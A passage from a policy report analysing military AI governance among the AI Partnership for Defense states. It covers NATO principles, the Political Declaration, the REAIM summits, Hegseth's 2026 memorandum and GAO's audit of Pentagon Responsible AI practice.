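France's position combines two concerns, and a system can satisfy one without the other. Access to the data helps engineers find bias and errors, which is an ethical gain whoever built the system. Independence from foreign suppliers is a strategic aim that a French-made system could meet even if nobody could explain how it worked. Stanley-Lockman noted that protectionism "straddles the line" here, and warned that treating sovereignty as part of responsibility could hinder cooperation between allies.

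The worry has since spread beyond France. Cole and Wilkinson report fears in Westminster of an American "kill switch", meaning that Washington could disable technology British forces rely on. Testing cannot rule this out, because a system may work flawlessly until its supplier turns it off.

### Civilian rules carried into defence

The Australian method borrowed "contestability" from the government's civilian AI principles. When a system significantly affects a person, community or environment, people should have a timely way to challenge its use or output. This makes sense in personnel work, where an officer whom an algorithm passes over for promotion can ask for the reasons and for a person to review the case. It is much harder to apply to a targeting system, because the people it affects most cannot object before an attack. The method gives little guidance on where contestability should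 stop, and Stanley-Lockman advised the United States to find out whether joint projects with Australia could face formal challenges. Britain has a similar compulsory rule that AI that may affect human well-being must come with clearly signposted "avenues for redress".

Canada's Department of National Defence is subject to the civilian federal directive on automated decisions and to algorithmic impact assessments, which examine what a system could do to people's rights, health and economic interests. The department has already failed to protect personal information adequately in a project that used AI to improve workplace diversity. It concedes that some of its military uses may fall outside the civilian policy, and expects the gap to widen. The civilian rules therefore apply most clearly to office work and may not cover combat, where mistakes do the most harm. Where no rule applies, the department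 tells its senior managers to write guidance together.

Australia has a similar gap. Its civilian agencies had to publish statements on how they use AI, but the government exempted defence and intelligence bodies, according to iTnews' *Gov agencies have six months to disclose how they use AI*.

European members had their own civilian model in the European Union's principles for trustworthy AI. Finland, Estonia, France, Germany and the Netherlands cited these principles in a joint paper on defence, although EU rules on AI largely exempt the military. Airbus engineers tried the EU's assessment list on the future combat aircraft and found most of its questions useful. They also judged cyber security "relatively uncritical from an ethical point of view". DoD would probably disagree, since it treats security as part of reliability. Starting from a civilian list saves work, but the list still needs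 additions to cover the dangers specific to war.

### Where the partnership and the American principles appear

Singapore's officials have expressed support for the partnership. In October 2021 Ng called it "effective in bringing together like-minded countries", and Singapore's Ministry of Defence (2025) listed it among the initiatives Singapore supports. Singapore's principles came before Ng's remark, so the remark is not evidence that the partnership produced them.

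Britain had hosted the partnership's fourth meeting and Canada its fifth, but their own texts mention neither the partnership nor the American principles. The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 discusses allies at some length, describes its principles as closely aligned with NATO's and supports NATO's work on a certification standard. Canada's strategy names NATO, the Five Eyes intelligence partners and JAIC, which it cites as a model for its own AI centre.

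The meetings may still have had some influence despite the omission. The partnership, unlike NATO, has not published principles that a ministry can cite. Officials may also have used ideas from the meetings without recording where they heard them, and the Netherlands even posted an exchange officer to JAIC to work on responsible AI.

The American principles are easier to trace in member states' documents. Australia's method lists them as one framework a project might use, and compares its own facet of trust with the American principle of reliability. Japan's Ministry of Defense drew most heavily on American work. It begins its account of foreign efforts with DoD's five principles and the Pathway, and presents its technical requirements as consistent with other countries' principles. An appendix matches those requirements with 14 tools from CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit, including software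 that detects bias, estimates uncertainty and spots data unlike the training data.

Japan's account of international efforts omits the partnership, although Japan was a founding member. Japan's use of the toolkit is not evidence that Japan got it through the partnership, because the toolkit was public.

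## Whether common norms emerged: shared commitments and the American change of policy

Four tests, each harder to pass than the last, show how far a group of states shares a norm. States pass the wording test if they describe a duty in similar terms. They pass the procedure test if they also check their systems in similar ways, so that one ministry can use another's results. They pass the obligation test if they accept, by treaty or public promise, that the standard applies to their own forces, and they have a common norm only once they pass this test. The conduct test requires that someone outside the ministry be able to find out whether it kept its promise. States do not always pass the tests in this order, since they can promise to test AI rigorously without agreeing on how to do it.

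Several members of the partnership pass the wording test, but this is weak evidence that the partnership influenced them. The law of armed conflict already bound them all, so two ministries that write it into their AI policies will use similar wording even if their officials have never met. Many members also drew on civilian AI principles, and nine of the 16 belonged to NATO when it adopted its own. According to NATO (2021), its defence ministers agreed to these on 21 October 2021, which was also the second day of the partnership's fourth meeting. A phrase in a Danish policy from the following year could have come from either meeting, or from the American principles, which were publicly available online.

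The public record contains no official's account of changing a draft after a meeting and no wording that only members use, either of which would be better evidence.

### NATO's principles of responsible use

NATO's commitment goes furthest of those that members share. Its six principles are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They cover all five American principles and add lawfulness. The allies committed to ensuring that the AI they develop or consider deploying follows these principles, according to NATO (2022). This passes the obligation test, although it is a political commitment and not a treaty.

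NATO has moved more slowly on procedures. Its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board first met in February 2023 and began work on a certification standard for Responsible AI. In July 2024 allied leaders revised the strategy, kept the six principles and called for assessment templates, standards and shared testing. NATO's summary says allied test facilities "need to be able to determine" whether an application follows the principles, which implies that some could not yet do so. The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology*, updated on 30 November 2026, lists the start of work on the standard but not its completion.

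The review board is a weak check on conduct because its job, as NATO describes it, is to help allies apply the principles, which is closer to advice than inspection. Its members are allied representatives from government, universities, companies and civil society. NATO's principles also cannot be a norm for the whole partnership, because five members are outside the alliance.

### The Political Declaration

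More members joined the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), a set of guidelines that the United States developed that year. It lists 46 states, including 14 of the partnership's 16 members but not Norway or Israel. Israel had endorsed the declaration by October 2024, when Deputy Secretary Hicks put the total at almost 60, according to DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’* (2024).

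The other 32 states on the first list, including Libya, Malawi and San Marino, did not belong to the partnership, so governments evidently did not need to attend its meetings to accept this wording.

American influence on the text is much easier to show. Shawn Steene, a DoD official who worked on the declaration, wrote a commentary on it with Jenks, an adviser to the US Army on the law of war. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) traces the declaration's measure on bias to DoD's equitable principle and notes how similar NATO's version is. The measures on well-defined uses and on switching off a misbehaving system also closely follow DoD's reliable and governable principles. Other measures add to the American list, such as having senior officials oversee "high-consequence" systems and training users to resist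 automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily.

The declaration's ten measures set out what states "should" do, but the endorsing states also promise that they "will" implement them and release "appropriate information" about their progress. That passes the obligation test if a public promise counts, although Steene and Jenks stress that the declaration creates no new legal obligations. The declaration does not pass the procedure test. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) welcomed it as a blueprint for a growing consensus but accepted that it was not a detailed framework. In March 2024 the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries, and the endorsing states planned three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Such groups let officials compare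 their methods, roughly as the partnership already did.

The declaration fails the conduct test by design. Under it, states should make the methods and data behind their AI auditable by "their relevant defense personnel", and Steene and Jenks explain that nobody outside a state's own defence establishment needs to be able to audit them. An ally that receives the hypothetical vehicle finder therefore gains no right to examine the photographs used to train it.

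### The summits on military AI

Other members led a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands organised the first in The Hague in February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. It drew some 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and civil society, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2023). About 60 countries, including China, endorsed its "call to action". Lee's *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* reports that about 60 countries endorsed a more practical "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024. They included the United States and Singapore, whose defence minister spoke as a co-host, according to MINDEF Singapore's *Dr Ng* (2024). Neither text was legally binding.

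The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, went less well. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its 20 principles on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged risk assessments, robust testing and the sharing of information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". That exception lets a government withhold anything it considers sensitive, so the text also fails the conduct test.

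The United States and China both declined to sign. By July the number of endorsing states had risen to 45, including 13 members of the partnership, according to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). The three members that had not endorsed it were the United States, Israel and Estonia. Several people at the summit told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some governments hesitant to sign (Waldersee, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026). This might explain Estonia's absence, though it is only a guess, based on the fact that its neighbours Latvia and Lithuania had also endorsed the American declaration but not this text.

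| Commitment | Partnership members | United States | Shared procedures | Check on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO principles (2021) | 9 at adoption, 11 since 2024 | Took part as an ally | Templates and a certification standard, under development | Review board that helps allies apply the principles |
| Political Declaration (2023) | At least 15; Norway was not on the November 2023 list | Developed it | Working groups | Each state decides what to publish |
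| REAIM summit text (2026) | 13 | Declined to sign | General advice on risk assessment and testing | Voluntary sharing of information |

Most members were thus willing to make a public commitment without the United States, which had founded their forum. This is better evidence of a norm than their earlier endorsements, which could have been a courtesy to Washington, but it does not show how their forces behave.

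### How Hegseth redefined Responsible AI

American policy had changed four weeks before the Spanish summit. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. It was one of three coordinated memoranda issued that day on AI, data and innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

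Most of the memorandum is about speed. Hegseth describes military AI as a race and argues that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the match between a system's behaviour and what people intend). He told CDAO to get the latest commercial models to the troops within 30 days of their public release. He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and he named testing and certification among the areas where he wanted to remove "blockers". This power could matter more than the memorandum's rhetoric, because the 2020 principles, the Pathway and the toolkit are all departmental policy, and the board could in theory excuse a project from any of them.

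One paragraph, headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", deals with Responsible AI itself. Hegseth sets two requirements for the models DoD uses.

The first is objectivity. DoD must not use models with "ideological 'tuning'" that keeps them from answering truthfully, and CDAO had 90 days to create benchmarks for objectivity as a primary criterion in buying models. The memorandum does not explain how to measure objectivity. The equitable principle of 2020 instead concerns unintended bias. For example, a vehicle-detection model trained on desert photographs might miss lorries in snow. It could pass an objectivity test because it has no ideology, but it would still need correcting under the equitable principle.

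Hegseth also wants models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". AI companies often restrict how customers may use their models. DoD officials had 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. If the maker of the vehicle finder forbade its use in choosing targets, DoD would insist on removing the ban.

That would settle who decides but not whether the software is fit for the new task. Software that DoD tested only for counting vehicles has not been shown to be accurate in targeting, so the "reliable" principle would require new tests even where targeting is lawful and the contract allows it. The new rule and the old principle are compatible on paper, but they would conflict in practice if officials treated a contractual right to use a model as a reason to skip those tests.

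### The case for the change and the objections

Hegseth's main reason is competition. Emil Michael, DoD's head of research and engineering, said in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* that "Speed defines victory in the AI era". President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued in June 2026, adds an argument about authority. Trump holds that trust in the armed forces rests on an unbroken chain of command from elected leaders to the troops, and he wants to prevent any company from disabling or altering a system that troops depend on. He also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

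The argument about authority is serious, because a company answers to its owners and it is hard to see why its terms of service should override a lawful order from an elected government. Britain and France have the same worry about American suppliers. But lawfulness is a low standard for software. The law of armed conflict prohibits attacks on civilians but does not specify how many false detections a vehicle-detection model may make. A company's restrictions can be a crude safeguard against using a model for something it does badly, and if DoD removes them, it needs strong testing of its own.

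Hegseth revised the term "Responsible AI" but did not abolish it. Defense One (2026) counted Responsible AI and ethical considerations, along with diversity policy, among the strategy's targets, which is an understandable reading given the heading.

European critics are more concerned about how the change affects allies. In *Europeanising NATO* (2026), the Estonian research institute ICDS argues that allies on both sides of the Atlantic had begun to agree on principles for military AI before the United States "cast aside many of the concerns" behind NATO's strategy. European governments had assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would continue to follow those principles. ICDS contrasts American haste with a European preference for safety, transparency and accountability. The contrast is real but overstated, because in 2025 NATO's leaders, including European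 ones, endorsed a plan to bring new technology into service within 24 months and to help allies accept more risk.

### Whether the 2020 principles are still in force

Hegseth's memorandum neither repeals nor mentions the five principles. *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) published for Congress on 14 October 2026, still defines Responsible AI as the approach that implements them, so they appear to remain in force. But their authority is weaker, because Hegseth ordered CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memorandum, which should prevail over any guidance that conflicts with it.

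Trump's June memorandum requires AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, calls for rigorous testing, and holds commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties. These requirements overlap with the reliable, governable and responsible principles. The memorandum has no clear counterpart to the traceable principle, and it forbids "ideological bias" without mentioning unintended bias.

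Trump also rescinded the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security and gave Hegseth 90 days to update DoD's directive on autonomous weapons. If the update drops the directive's reference to the 2020 principles, the toolkit will lose its strongest link to a binding rule.

Neither Hegseth's memorandum nor Trump's withdraws the American endorsement of the Political Declaration, so on paper the United States still promises other states that it will minimise unintended bias and keep its systems auditable. But Hegseth mentions allies mainly as a source of "access, capabilities, investments, and insights", and Trump told the intelligence agencies to study foreign AI governance that threatens American security or competitiveness. Neither memorandum mentions the partnership, which Esper had presented as a way to shape international norms.

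### What the auditors found

GAO's audit comes closest to passing the conduct test, since an office outside DoD examined how the department applied its own principles and published the results. Between June and August 2025, GAO surveyed ten parts of DoD about one AI project each, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or had started to do so. But four respondents said none of their project's requirements matched the six tenets of Responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's results once it was in service. GAO warned that ten projects cannot represent the department, which had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026.

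Some obstacles were mundane. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force reported that companies would not reveal enough about their models' data and algorithms. France made the same complaint about foreign suppliers. "Any lawful use" contracts will not solve this problem, because they widen what DoD may do with a model without giving it more information about how the model works.

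GAO's findings on collaboration were worse. DoD's Responsible AI Working Council, where its branches were supposed to solve problems together, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including the generative AI toolkit. Officials from four parts of DoD told GAO that they had run into problems in those months that collaboration could have eased. The meetings stopped around the time CDAO was hosting allies in Virginia to discuss how to implement Responsible AI. The council still had no charter, and GAO warned that it could stop meeting again.

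CDAO was also short of staff. It was authorised to fill ten Responsible AI positions, including an AI ethicist, but had filled three by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). In April, 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort were unfinished, almost four years after Hicks signed it.

GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing, and DoD agreed to both. But CDAO officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the office's restructuring. The restructuring followed the office's move under the research and engineering chief, which Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered on 14 August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The office apparently kept its name, since GAO still called it CDAO in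 October 2026.

DoD was already struggling to carry out its principles while it was still recommending them to allies, so Hegseth's memorandum is not to blame for all of this. The council stopped meeting more than a year before he issued the memorandum, and GAO completed its survey five months before it.

### Smaller groups and the meaning of words

Some practical work happens in smaller groups, such as the new US-British partnership on AI and autonomy. Paul Robards, an Australian defence official, told DefenseScoop in 2024 that AUKUS, the pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, was part of Australia's work with the United States on responsible AI. In Europe, six NATO allies agreed in June 2025 to set up a network of "innovation ranges", where forces can try out new technology. Four of them (Estonia, Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden) belong to the AI Partnership for Defense,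 but the United States is not one of the six. The Latvian range ran its first testing campaign for uncrewed systems in March 2026.

These examples do not prove that the work has moved to smaller groups. AUKUS was active while the partnership was still announcing meetings, and governments often cooperate through several groups at once. But a small group has advantages on the procedure test, because its members can test the same drone on the same range and observe its failures together, which 16 delegations cannot do at a conference. Countries outside the group, though, such as Singapore and Israel in all three cases, have no say in the methods.

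Small groups will also have to agree on what their terms mean. Steene and Jenks acknowledge that states interpret even "artificial intelligence" and "autonomy" differently, and *Pathways to Action*, the text of the 2026 summit, recognises a need for "enhanced shared understandings" of the risks (REAIM, 2026). Hegseth has made the problem worse for another important term, "Responsible AI". In Washington it now includes freedom from a supplier's restrictions, while in London it refers to the work of officers who assess ethical risk. An American and a British official could each certify the vehicle finder as responsible and mean different things, so a British commander would still have to ask what the Americans had tested.
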